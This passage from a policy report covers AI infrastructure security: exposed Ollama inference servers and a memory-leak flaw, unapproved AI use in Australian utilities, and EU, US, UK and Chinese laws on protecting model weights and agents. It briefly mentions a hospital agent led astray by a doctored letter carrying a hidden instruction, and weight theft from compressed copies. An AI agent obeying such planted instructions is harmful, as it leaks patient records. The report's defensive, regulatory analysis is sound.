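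These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, but the decoys do show that attackers look for AI servers and know how the software works. Decoys can't measure how often attackers succeed against real organisations. Wiz advises operators to treat any server that is on the internet without a login as already compromised. That seems sensible for planning, even if it is too pessimistic about some of the 23,000 persistent hosts.

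SentinelLABS had warned in January that exposed Ollama hosts were so alike that one flaw could affect a large share of them at once. On 5 May 2026 Cyera disclosed such a flaw, which could let a stranger read parts of an Ollama server's memory, including users' questions, the operator's instructions to the model and the keys to other systems. Cyera put the number of Ollama servers on the public internet at about 300,000. That is an upper limit on how many were vulnerable, because The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the flaw affected only versions before 0.17.1. Cyera does not report that anyone used the flaw to take data.

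Operators had little chance to act early. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, Ollama released the corrected version on 25 February but did not label it as a security fix. For 69 days, an operator who read the release notes and installed only urgent updates would have had no reason to install this one. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Windows and Mac, but on Linux, which most servers use, operators have to rerun the installer.

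Wiz found that attackers often work faster than this, exploiting a flaw as soon as the fix appears in a program's public code. Intruder's scan suggests that operators can be far behind. In a sample of installations of one AI tool, which Marr does not name, over 90% had serious known flaws. When Intruder checked again a week later, researchers had just found a new flaw that affected every installation.

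### Unapproved AI in Australian infrastructure companies

External scans can't detect an employee pasting a confidential report into a public chatbot. *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, by Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, covers this problem. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the researchers interviewed 32 executives, managers and other senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy, or water and sewerage.

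Staff used AI tools without approval at every organisation except one, which had blocked such tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. One interviewee elsewhere estimated that 80% or 90% of people used unapproved AI, and another admitted writing a technical report with it. Most of this use was for ordinary office work, such as drafting documents, summarising regulations and helping with code.

The organisations had seen some leaks. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and commercially confidential material, and at one organisation they had shared code containing personal information. Another organisation's monitoring software raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. Interviewees mostly regarded the damage as minor. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues are more concerned, partly because some interviewees judged severity by whether customer data had leaked, when a leak without customer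 data, such as an engineering drawing of a water plant, can also be serious.

Security work starts from a list of an organisation's systems, and two practices make that list harder to keep. Some employees had built their own AI tools for searching company documents, and the IT department learned of the tools only when the employees wanted to share them. Suppliers also added AI features to software the organisation had already approved, sometimes without much notice, so a complete list of approved programs might not show which ones contained AI. One interviewee complained that suppliers change the underlying model whenever they like.

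Interviewees said they had found no unapproved agents. This is the least certain result, because managers may not know about agents that staff set up without telling them. Several also said that administrators could install whatever they liked. The study covers three sectors, and the researchers recruited through professional networks, so hospitals may differ. Still, these organisations already have legal duties to manage security risks, and unapproved use was close to universal among them.

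Most interviewees preferred monitoring and training to bans, because a ban tends to move unapproved use to personal phones, where nobody can see it. Many had also bought an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. If staff don't get tools, one said, "they'll find a way to get the tools". Approved tools reduced unapproved use but did not end it.

### What is known about frontier developers

No outside body appears to have published a rating of a named developer against RAND's five security levels. Anthropic's policy includes measures that roughly match part of SL3, but that is the company's own account. A rating would be difficult because each level is a judgement about which attackers would probably fail, and most developers would not want to publish the details behind the rating.

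The number of publicly known break-ins would be a poor substitute for a rating. The public usually learns of an intrusion when the intruder announces it or the police make an arrest, and a foreign intelligence service that had copied a model's weights would try to avoid both.

### Wanted and actual measures

The table sets the measures that practitioners want, or probably want, beside what researchers have found.

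| Measure | What researchers found | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all AI systems | Unapproved AI use at 26 of 27 organisations (Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues) | Managers' own accounts, from three sectors |
| Logins | No login on 80% of sampled Ollama servers (Hou and colleagues) or 31% (Marr) | Covers only servers visible from the internet |
| Encrypted connections | Over 40% of services used plain HTTP (Hou and colleagues) | Includes services unrelated to AI |
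| Separate networks | No measurement | Scans from outside can't see internal networks |
| Protected keys | Some chatbots displayed their keys to visitors (Marr) | Examples only, with no rate |
| Prompt updates | Serious known flaws in over 90% of installations of one tool (Marr) | One unnamed tool |
| Limits on agents | 48% of Ollama hosts could call tools (SentinelLABS); 92 open installations of Flowise, a program for building agents (Marr) | The ability to use tools may not mean that any are connected |
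| Logs and monitoring | Common for uploads to public chatbots, but not universal (Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues) | Says nothing about logs of agents |
| Incident plans and tests | No measurement | Known only inside each organisation |
| Protection of secret weights | No outside rating | Companies disclose little |

The best evidence concerns logins and encryption, which are also the easiest measures to test from outside. The lack of measurements in other rows doesn't mean that practice there is better. An operator who doesn't require a login probably hasn't separated the server from the payroll system either, though this is a guess.

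### Why practice falls short

Unsafe defaults best explain the missing logins. Open WebUI requires a login unless the operator turns this off, while Ollama doesn't require one by default. People often run the two together, so their operators are presumably similar. Yet Hou and colleagues got an answer without logging in from 0.5% of Open WebUI services and 80% of Ollama servers. Marr, using a different method, found 0.2% for Open WebUI (24 out of more than 12,000) and 31% for Ollama.

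The comparison is imperfect because people install Open WebUI so that others can reach it, whereas some Ollama servers are public by accident, and the scans miss the careful Ollama operators. Defaults also don't fully determine whether an installation is open. Wiz lists Flowise and Langflow, another program for building agents, among the tools that come without a login, but Marr found only about 3% of Flowise and 8% of Langflow installations open, so most of those operators had evidently added some protection. Effort may explain part of the difference from Ollama. Cyera recommends adding a login to Ollama by installing a separate program in front of it, which is more work than changing a setting.

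Ignorance could also explain many of these cases. Marr describes operators who clearly thought their systems were internal, and the container version of Ollama makes that an easy mistake. Staff involved in the Australian leaks often did not realise that a document was sensitive or that a tool was unapproved. Training would help prevent such leaks, but technicians who believe a server is private have no reason to look up how to protect it.

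Marr and most of the Irish and British interviewees put much of the blame on speed. In Australia, the problem was often that organisations moved too slowly. Some plan budgets four or five years ahead, so staff who wanted AI found their own tools while waiting for an approved one. A rule that added months to each approval could make this worse.

Cost can't be the main reason a system has no login. It helps to explain the use of unapproved chatbots, because an approved one needs a paid licence for each person, and it is probably the main obstacle to reaching the upper RAND levels.

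A shortage of staff has the least direct evidence. The Australian interviewees spoke more about a lack of expertise, and some relied on consultants. Staff numbers probably matter most for updates. Wiz tells operators to install fixes immediately instead of waiting for scheduled maintenance, and a hospital group with two or three people maintaining all its servers may not always manage that.

If default settings are the largest cause of open servers, a few software makers could close more of them, including those in homes, than thousands of separate operators would. But a new default would mostly protect new installations. A technician who set up an open server on Linux last year would still have to update it by hand, and might also have to change the setting.

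## What existing laws require

An organisation that leaves an inference server open to strangers usually breaks no AI-specific law. The AI laws that mention security mostly cover companies that supply AI for sensitive uses or train the largest models. Most require an "appropriate" or "adequate" level of protection, or require a company to write its own security plan and follow it, and they seldom name specific measures. Older laws on patient data and essential services cover more organisations because they apply whether or not a system contains AI.

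### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest rules for AI systems cover those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The second is through Annex I, which lists existing product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product.

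The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must include measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

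These are mostly the AI-specific attacks in NIST's taxonomy. Article 15 doesn't mention logins, separate networks or patches. It doesn't mention indirect prompt injection either, but the doctored referral letter would probably count as an attempt to change a system's output by exploiting a vulnerability. The word "appropriate" makes the duty possible to meet, since no model is immune to prompt injection.

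The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An organisation that builds a system for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

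Article 15 covers the AI system, not the building or the servers. One of the Act's recitals says that providers should also take the underlying infrastructure into account "as appropriate", according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs and have no binding force of their own.

### New dates and missing standards

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to National Law Review. The delay covers both Article 15 and the deployers' duties in Article 26.

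The main reason was that the harmonised standards were late. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A standard for Article 15 could define "appropriate" in terms an engineer can check. In the recitals to the amendment, the European Union blames delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing.

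ETSI's EN 304 223 doesn't fill this gap by itself, because a European standard gives a company the legal presumption only if the Commission has requested the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. A security patch probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but replacing the underlying AI model might. The exemption could therefore give a supplier a reason to keep an old AI model in service longer than its security team would like.

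| EU duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Security of the largest general-purpose models (AI Act, Article 55) | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting of exploited flaws in products (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 |
| Security of high-risk systems in Annex III (AI Act, Article 15) | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| Products secure by default (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 |
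| Security of high-risk AI in regulated products (AI Act, Article 15) | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in US state law.

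Providers of these models must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. AI laws rarely mention physical infrastructure. Recital 115, as quoted on the same site, gives some idea of what "adequate" means. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the risks to consider, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", partly through physical access controls. A developer could use this as a checklist, but the recital doesn't specify how strong any of the protections should be.

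The July amendment did not postpone this duty. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission could begin enforcement a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

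It is less clear how far Article 55 covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But recital 115 calls for protection throughout the model's lifecycle, which suggests that a developer planning to release a model should secure its weights during training. The case for coverage is weakest for a model that a company keeps permanently for its own research, although the draft SL5 standard treats such models as the most important to protect.

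Most of the detail is in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Under Commitment 6, a company that signs the code defines a Security Goal stating which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These have to include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The company then puts measures in place to meet the goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists some of these measures: a registry of devices that hold the model weights, limits on physical access, background checks and outside security reviews.

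A signatory can replace a listed measure with another if it explains to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how the alternative achieves the same objective. It must also describe how far its protections match relevant standards or guidance, and the code gives RAND's report on securing weights as an example. The AI Office may therefore learn how a developer's protections compare with RAND's security levels, but the code doesn't make any level compulsory. However, a developer that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services must include those attacks in its security goal, so it could not plan only for the attackers in SL3.

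Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for the risk of misuse, since thieves gain little from stealing a model weaker than one they can download for free. But a developer's duty can end when another company releases the weights of a stronger model, even though the developer may still want to protect its own weights for commercial reasons.

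A provider can comply with Article 55 without signing the code. The Act lets a provider either rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists or show the Commission that it has adequate alternatives. The European Union notes in its amendment that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and do not give a company the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and unsafe defaults

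The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Of these laws, it comes closest to addressing the missing logins found by internet scans. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess the risks of each product and, where applicable, deliver it with a "secure by default configuration". They must also protect products from unauthorised access, for example through authentication, and sell them without known exploitable flaws. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change this date.

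An inference server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet as soon as it is installed would be hard to defend under these requirements. Ollama's ordinary version, which is closed to other computers, would be easier to defend than its container version. A manufacturer might argue that the operator chose to publish the port, so the Act may not always require a password.

The Act applies only to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes free software without making money from it is not a manufacturer. A company that gives a program away can still count as a manufacturer if it uses the program to sell other services. Foundations and other organisations that support free software intended for commercial use are "open-source software stewards". They need a cybersecurity policy and have to cooperate with authorities, but they don't have to meet the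 secure-by-default requirement.

Two programs with the same unsafe default could therefore have different legal duties, depending on how their makers earn money. Many AI systems run on free software, so this difference affects how much the Act can achieve. But a company that builds free components into a product it sells takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole product, which should give it a reason to fix unsafe settings before delivery.

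The Act also has limits that matter for AI. Products on the market before December 2027 have to meet the new requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that, so installed servers can stay as they are. Medical devices are outside the Act because they have their own legislation. A file of model weights may also be outside it, since the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. However, a company that sells the weights as part of a program would be selling a product.

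A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, so a manufacturer subject to both doesn't have to prove its cybersecurity twice. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the July amendment to the AI Act repeats it in a new Article 42(3) to make it easier to find.

### California, New York and Illinois

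Three US states have laws on the safety of the most capable models, and all three address security by requiring large developers to publish a plan. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and its amended version applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Capitol News Illinois reports that the Illinois bill mirrors the other two, but it also requires annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

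The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is now called, show how few companies these laws reach:

- A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training).
- A frontier developer is a person or company that trains such a model or starts to train one.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

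The Act requires only the large developers to have a plan, which it calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the seventh of which is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. California's law has the same wording. Including insiders is useful because RAND considers them one of the biggest risks.

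Neither state sets a minimum level of security. The Illinois Act doesn't require encryption, multifactor logins, a limit on how many people can access the weights, or any of RAND's security levels. It requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but doesn't specify which ones. A developer that planned only for ordinary criminals could comply by publishing that plan and carrying it out.

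The requirement still has some force, because the developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. If a company promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights, ignoring that promise breaks the law. The company can change the promise, but it has to publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. It can also leave out details that would endanger its security, as long as it describes what kind of information is missing and why.

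The Act protects "unreleased" weights without defining the word. The developer in this example sells access to its older models but has never published their weights. If "unreleased" refers to the weights, the plan has to cover the older models too. If it refers to the models, the plan might cover only the newest one. The first reading fits the purpose better, since a thief can steal the weights of any model the public can't download.

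New York amended its law before it took effect to follow California's model of a published framework. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a large developer's written protocol to describe reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. A regulator could have used that standard to argue that a plan was too weak. Companies benefit from similar duties in each state, but the amendment removed the strongest security standard in any of the three laws.

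**When the Illinois duties start.** The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a large developer doesn't need a framework under it until 1 January 2028. Some summaries omit this difference. LegiScan's begins with the framework and ends with "Effective January 1, 2027", without mentioning 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is more accurate, noting that many of the main duties begin in 2028. The signed text gives these dates:

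| Duty in Illinois | Who has it | From |
|---|---|---|
| File a statement of ownership and contacts with the state | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a basic report with each new model | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Write, publish and follow a framework, including security of weights | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
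| Hire an independent auditor each year | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |

Illinois won't require a framework until 2028, but the delay will make little difference to developers covered by California's law, which have had to publish one since January 2026. The Illinois drafters may have relied on this, since from 2027 their law requires a large developer's report on each new model to summarise the risk assessments made under its framework.

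In Illinois, the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, or if the harm qualifies under another part of the definition. A theft by a foreign intelligence service that used the weights quietly would probably not trigger a report.

### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute sets a general security standard for AI systems or model weights. The federal government twice used executive powers to address the protection of weights, but withdrew both attempts in 2025.

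President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government the physical and cybersecurity measures they used to protect the models' weights, but it did not require any particular level of protection. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, published that same month, would have gone much further. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies that wanted to build large data centres abroad under its approval scheme would have had to accept conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and staff. These included the controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue that the US government expects of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Companies would have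 had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

This was the closest the US had come to a detailed federal security rule for AI infrastructure. It attached security conditions to export permission, so a developer that kept its chips and weights in the US would not have had to meet them. Opponents mainly objected to the limits on sales to many countries, so the rule's withdrawal is weak evidence that the security conditions were unworkable.

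Federal rules on particular industries remain in force. For the hospital group, the most important is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It requires hospitals to analyse the risks to electronic patient information, give each user a unique identity, verify who is asking for access, and record activity in the systems that hold the information. It also binds companies that store or process the information for a hospital. Some measures are "addressable", meaning a hospital can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. In January 2025 the US health department proposed removing most of this flexibility and requiring multifactor logins, encryption, separate networks and an inventory of systems. The proposal covers several of the ordinary measures a hospital group's AI system needs, although the department wrote it for health IT in general.

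**Attempts to override state law.** In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so developers still have to comply with California's law and prepare for the other two.

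Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to its own Act if the federal incident-reporting and audit requirements are at least roughly equivalent. A developer could then choose to follow the federal version, and violating it would also violate the Illinois Act. This would reduce duplicate work, but the conditions for designation cover reporting, audits and catastrophic risk in general and do not specifically require the federal document to protect weights.

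### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on the security of AI models, and the government's AI security code is voluntary. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, deals with the infrastructure that models run on. The House of Commons approved the bill's general principles in January 2026. The bill would extend the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which already cover parts of the health service and larger cloud companies.

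As introduced, the bill treats a data centre as an essential service if its computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if an organisation runs the centre only for itself. A rack of current AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, so fewer than ten racks could reach the lower threshold. Operators would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to their systems, and later regulations would set the details. The bill would also cover larger companies that manage other organisations' IT.

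The hospital group's four servers might draw about 40 kilowatts in total, far below either threshold, but the commercial data centre that houses them would probably be large enough for the bill to cover. The duty would therefore fall on the company that controls the building. The bill does not distinguish between AI chips and web servers, which is reasonable for power and cooling but provides no specific protection for model weights.

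China's Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who runs a network, including an AI service, to take technical measures against intrusion and keep network logs for at least six months. An amended version, in force since 1 January 2026, adds an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening its supervision of AI risks. The article does not list new security measures for companies. The older logging duty is more useful to an inspector because it sets a specific minimum period.

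### What the laws require of the hospital group

The hospital group has not trained a frontier model, so the three state laws don't apply to it, whatever its revenue. Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't apply either. Fine-tuning the open-weight model on the group's own records would probably not change this in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a general-purpose model does not automatically take on its provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for taking on those duties at roughly a third of the computing used to train the original model, far more than a hospital would use.

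Article 15 might apply, depending on what the agent does. If it only summarises records for doctors, it probably isn't high-risk. If the group uses it to help diagnose patients, it could be a medical device, with duties starting in August 2028. If it ranks emergency patients by urgency, it falls under Annex III, with duties starting in December 2027. If the group built the agent itself, it would be the provider as well as the deployer and could not leave Article 15 to a supplier.

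General laws matter more to the group. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires appropriate security for personal data. The NIS2 directive, which member states apply through their own laws, adds measures for medium-sized and large healthcare providers, including access control, supply-chain security, incident handling and, where appropriate, multifactor logins. In the US, the group has to follow HIPAA's Security Rule. An inference server that gave strangers access to patient information would be hard to reconcile with any of these laws, even though none of them mentions inference servers.

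Suppose the group instead puts the same model on a test machine with no patient records and forgets to add a login. Strangers could use its computing power for free, but HIPAA and the GDPR might not apply. NIS2 could still apply in Europe, because it covers the organisation's network as well as its data.

### What the laws require of the developer

The developer has the most specific duties and the most freedom in how to meet them. If it sells in the EU, Article 55 already requires adequate protection for its released models. If it had more than $500 million in revenue last year, California requires it to publish a plan for its unreleased weights, and the other two states will add similar duties. A developer with no office in Illinois can still fall under that state's filing requirement, which covers developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state.

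With revenue of $400 million, the developer would not have to publish a security plan in California or Illinois, but it would still have to report on new models and certain incidents. A young company with rich investors and few customers could have revenue this low and still hold weights that a foreign state wants to steal. The EU's Article 55 has no revenue threshold.

| Law | Hospital group | Developer |
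|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Only if the agent is high-risk and the group is its provider | Only for high-risk systems that it supplies |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Yes, for its largest models on the EU market |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duty as a user; its software suppliers have duties | Yes, for software or hardware products it sells in the EU |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Yes, but a published security plan only above $500 million in revenue |
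| HIPAA | Yes, in the US | Only if it handles patient information for a hospital |
| GDPR | Yes, in the EU | Yes, for personal data, wherever the law applies |
| NIS2 | Yes, if medium-sized or large | Possibly, if it also counts as a cloud or data centre company |

### What falls between them

The company that owns the hospital group's servers controls their firmware, which the group can't inspect. NIS2 covers most cloud and data centre companies in the EU, and the British bill would cover large data centres. In the US, HIPAA would bind the company if it stored or processed patient information for the group. If the company rented the same servers to an engineering firm, no general federal law would require it to check the firmware between tenants.

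Makers of inference servers have no legal duty to make them secure by default until December 2027, when a duty takes effect in the EU for commercial products only. Until then, it is up to operators to secure the servers. Even after that date, a free program without a commercial maker could keep an unsafe default.

Existing laws cover agents least well. Data protection law makes the hospital group responsible for the records its agent reads, so the group could be liable if the doctored letter caused a leak. But none of these laws specifies how narrow an agent's permissions should be, whether a person must approve risky actions, or how staff should test the agent with a hidden instruction. Article 15 comes closest by requiring systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, but it won't apply to an agent that only summarises records.

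## How to write a security rule that can be enforced

A legislature that wants to protect model weights, or the records a hospital's AI agent uses, can write the duty in four ways. It can specify the measures a company must take, specify the result the company must achieve, require the company to write and follow a plan, or require "reasonable" security. The choice largely determines whether anyone can enforce the rule and how soon it goes out of date.

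### Three types of rule and a general standard

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, names the equipment a company must use or the steps it must follow. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the company to study its own risks, write procedures to reduce them and, usually, follow those procedures.

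Their clearest example of a management-based rule is American food safety. Government inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Since 1996 meat and poultry companies have had to identify each point in their process where they could remove or reduce a hazard, set a limit for that point, monitor it and keep records. The companies choose the limits. Inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples.

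According to Coglianese and Lazer, a performance-based rule suits a problem where the government can measure the result cheaply, and a prescriptive rule suits companies that resemble each other and whose technology changes slowly. If neither condition holds, they see a strong case for requiring companies to write their own plans, because companies know their operations better than the government does. They add that companies may not use this knowledge well, because they have little reason to spend money for the public's benefit unless the government can make them plan seriously and carry out their plans.

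Theft of model weights is hard to measure because a competent spy leaves few traces, so a year without a known theft may only mean that nobody noticed one. The technology also changes quickly. Both facts favour rules that require security plans. But an inspector can check in a minute whether an inference server requires a login, and the result means the same thing at a bank as at a hospital, so a rule could require the login directly. A law on AI infrastructure will therefore probably need more than one type of rule.

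A requirement of "reasonable" security fits none of the three types. It leaves a regulator or a court to decide what the company should have done, usually after something has gone wrong.

### One duty in four forms

The following drafts all protect a developer's unreleased weights. The numbers are only illustrations.

- Prescriptive: *A developer shall encrypt unreleased weights and keep them only on servers it has listed. Two authorised employees shall approve each copy. No more than 50 people may have access that lets them copy the weights.*
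- Performance-based: *A developer shall protect unreleased weights so that an independent team with 60 days, $1 million and an ordinary employee's access cannot remove a usable copy.*
- Management-based: *A developer shall write a plan to protect unreleased weights from the attackers it expects, obtain the regulator's approval, carry out the plan and revise it every year.*
- General standard: *A developer shall take reasonable measures to protect unreleased weights.*

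| Form | Can the company tell whether it complies? | Can an inspector tell? | Will it make sense in two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Yes | Yes, from access lists and copying logs | Two-person approval probably will; the limit of 50 may not |
| Performance-based | Only after a test | Yes, but another team might get a different result | The wording will, but $1 million may buy a much stronger attack |
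| Management-based | Yes, once it has an approved plan | Yes, by comparing practice with the plan | Yes, if the yearly revisions are serious |
| General standard | Only in obvious cases | Only with an expert, whom the company's expert may contradict | Yes |

The prescriptive draft is the easiest to check, but a developer could comply fully and still lose its weights through a flaw in its inference server. The performance-based draft comes closest to what the public cares about, but the word "usable" is its weak point. Brown and colleagues' compression experiment, described earlier, suggests that a thief may need only about a seventh of the original data, so a test that counted only complete copies would miss the theft.

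Under the management-based draft, most of the difficulty lies in approving the plan. Illinois requires large developers to follow their published plans but sets no minimum standard for those plans, so a company can comply with a weak one. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which Coglianese and Lazer describe, requires less. Companies must write a plan to use fewer toxic substances and have an authorised planner certify it, but they don't have to follow it, and the public can't read it. The state relies on companies finding savings as they plan and wanting to make them anyway. This could work for chemicals, which companies have to buy, but it is less likely to work for model weights, because a developer saves nothing by adding another layer of protection.

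### The British ban on default passwords

Manufacturers of cameras, speakers and other connected devices used to ship thousands of units with the same password, which attackers could look up. Britain banned these shared passwords from 29 April 2024. California had already done so in a law that passed in 2018 and took effect in 2020 (Schneier, 2024, *The UK Bans Default Passwords*).

The UK Government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires each password to be unique to the individual product or chosen by the user. A manufacturer may not number its passwords in sequence ("password1", "password2"), base them on public information, or derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption. An inspector can buy two units of the same model and compare their passwords. *Best Practices for IoT Security*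 (2020) says California's similar requirement is fairly easy to implement, is easy for users to manage, and needs little maintenance.

Even this narrow rule ends with a general standard. It bans passwords that are "otherwise guessable in a manner unacceptable as part of good industry practice", and defines good practice by what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would do. The specific bans cover most cases, so experts need to argue only about methods the drafters did not foresee.

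Copying the wording for AI would leave two large gaps. The rule governs any passwords a product has but doesn't require it to have one, so an inference server with no login would comply. It also excludes the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other, which are the kind an agent holds.

The evidence on compliance is encouraging but thin. When the law took effect, SafeShark, a company that sells compliance testing, found that 92 of 124 products failed the law's requirements, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. Many of these failures may not have involved passwords, because the law also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the period for which they will supply security updates.

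Moor (2026) reports a yearly survey in which 40.5% of 491 manufacturers worldwide provided such a contact in 2025, up from 35.6% a year earlier. The figure was 100% for the popular products that researchers sampled at three British retailers. Moor credits the British law. It probably helped, but the worldwide figure had been rising since the survey began, and popular brands at large retailers are the most likely to comply anyway. Penalties don't seem to explain the change, since the list of enforcement actions that OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, published for October 2025 to March 2026 contains none under this law.

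An experiment in the Netherlands shows why it makes sense to put the duty on manufacturers. In *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people the standard government advice to change default passwords and asked them to follow it on bestselling devices. In 50 of 84 attempts, participants found the password for an online account instead of the device's own password, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. The researchers found no shared default password on any of the six devices. That could reflect laws like Britain's, but there is no earlier measurement for comparison, and the researchers bought the devices in a country that the British law doesn't cover.

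### The American pipeline directives

In May 2021 a ransomware attack hit Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, responded that July with a directive that the eRulemaking Program says contained "specific, prescribed mitigation measures". Pipeline companies also had to prepare a response plan and hire a third party to review their security design every year, according to the Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021).

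Pipeline companies complained that TSA had applied office-computing practices to the systems that run physical equipment, according to Duo's *TSA Updates Security Requirements For Pipeline Operators*. An office computer can restart overnight to install an update, but a controller running a pump may not be able to. SecurityWeek, citing Politico, noted that so many companies asked for workarounds or more time that their requests overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team. A prescriptive rule stops being easy to administer once a large share of companies need exceptions.

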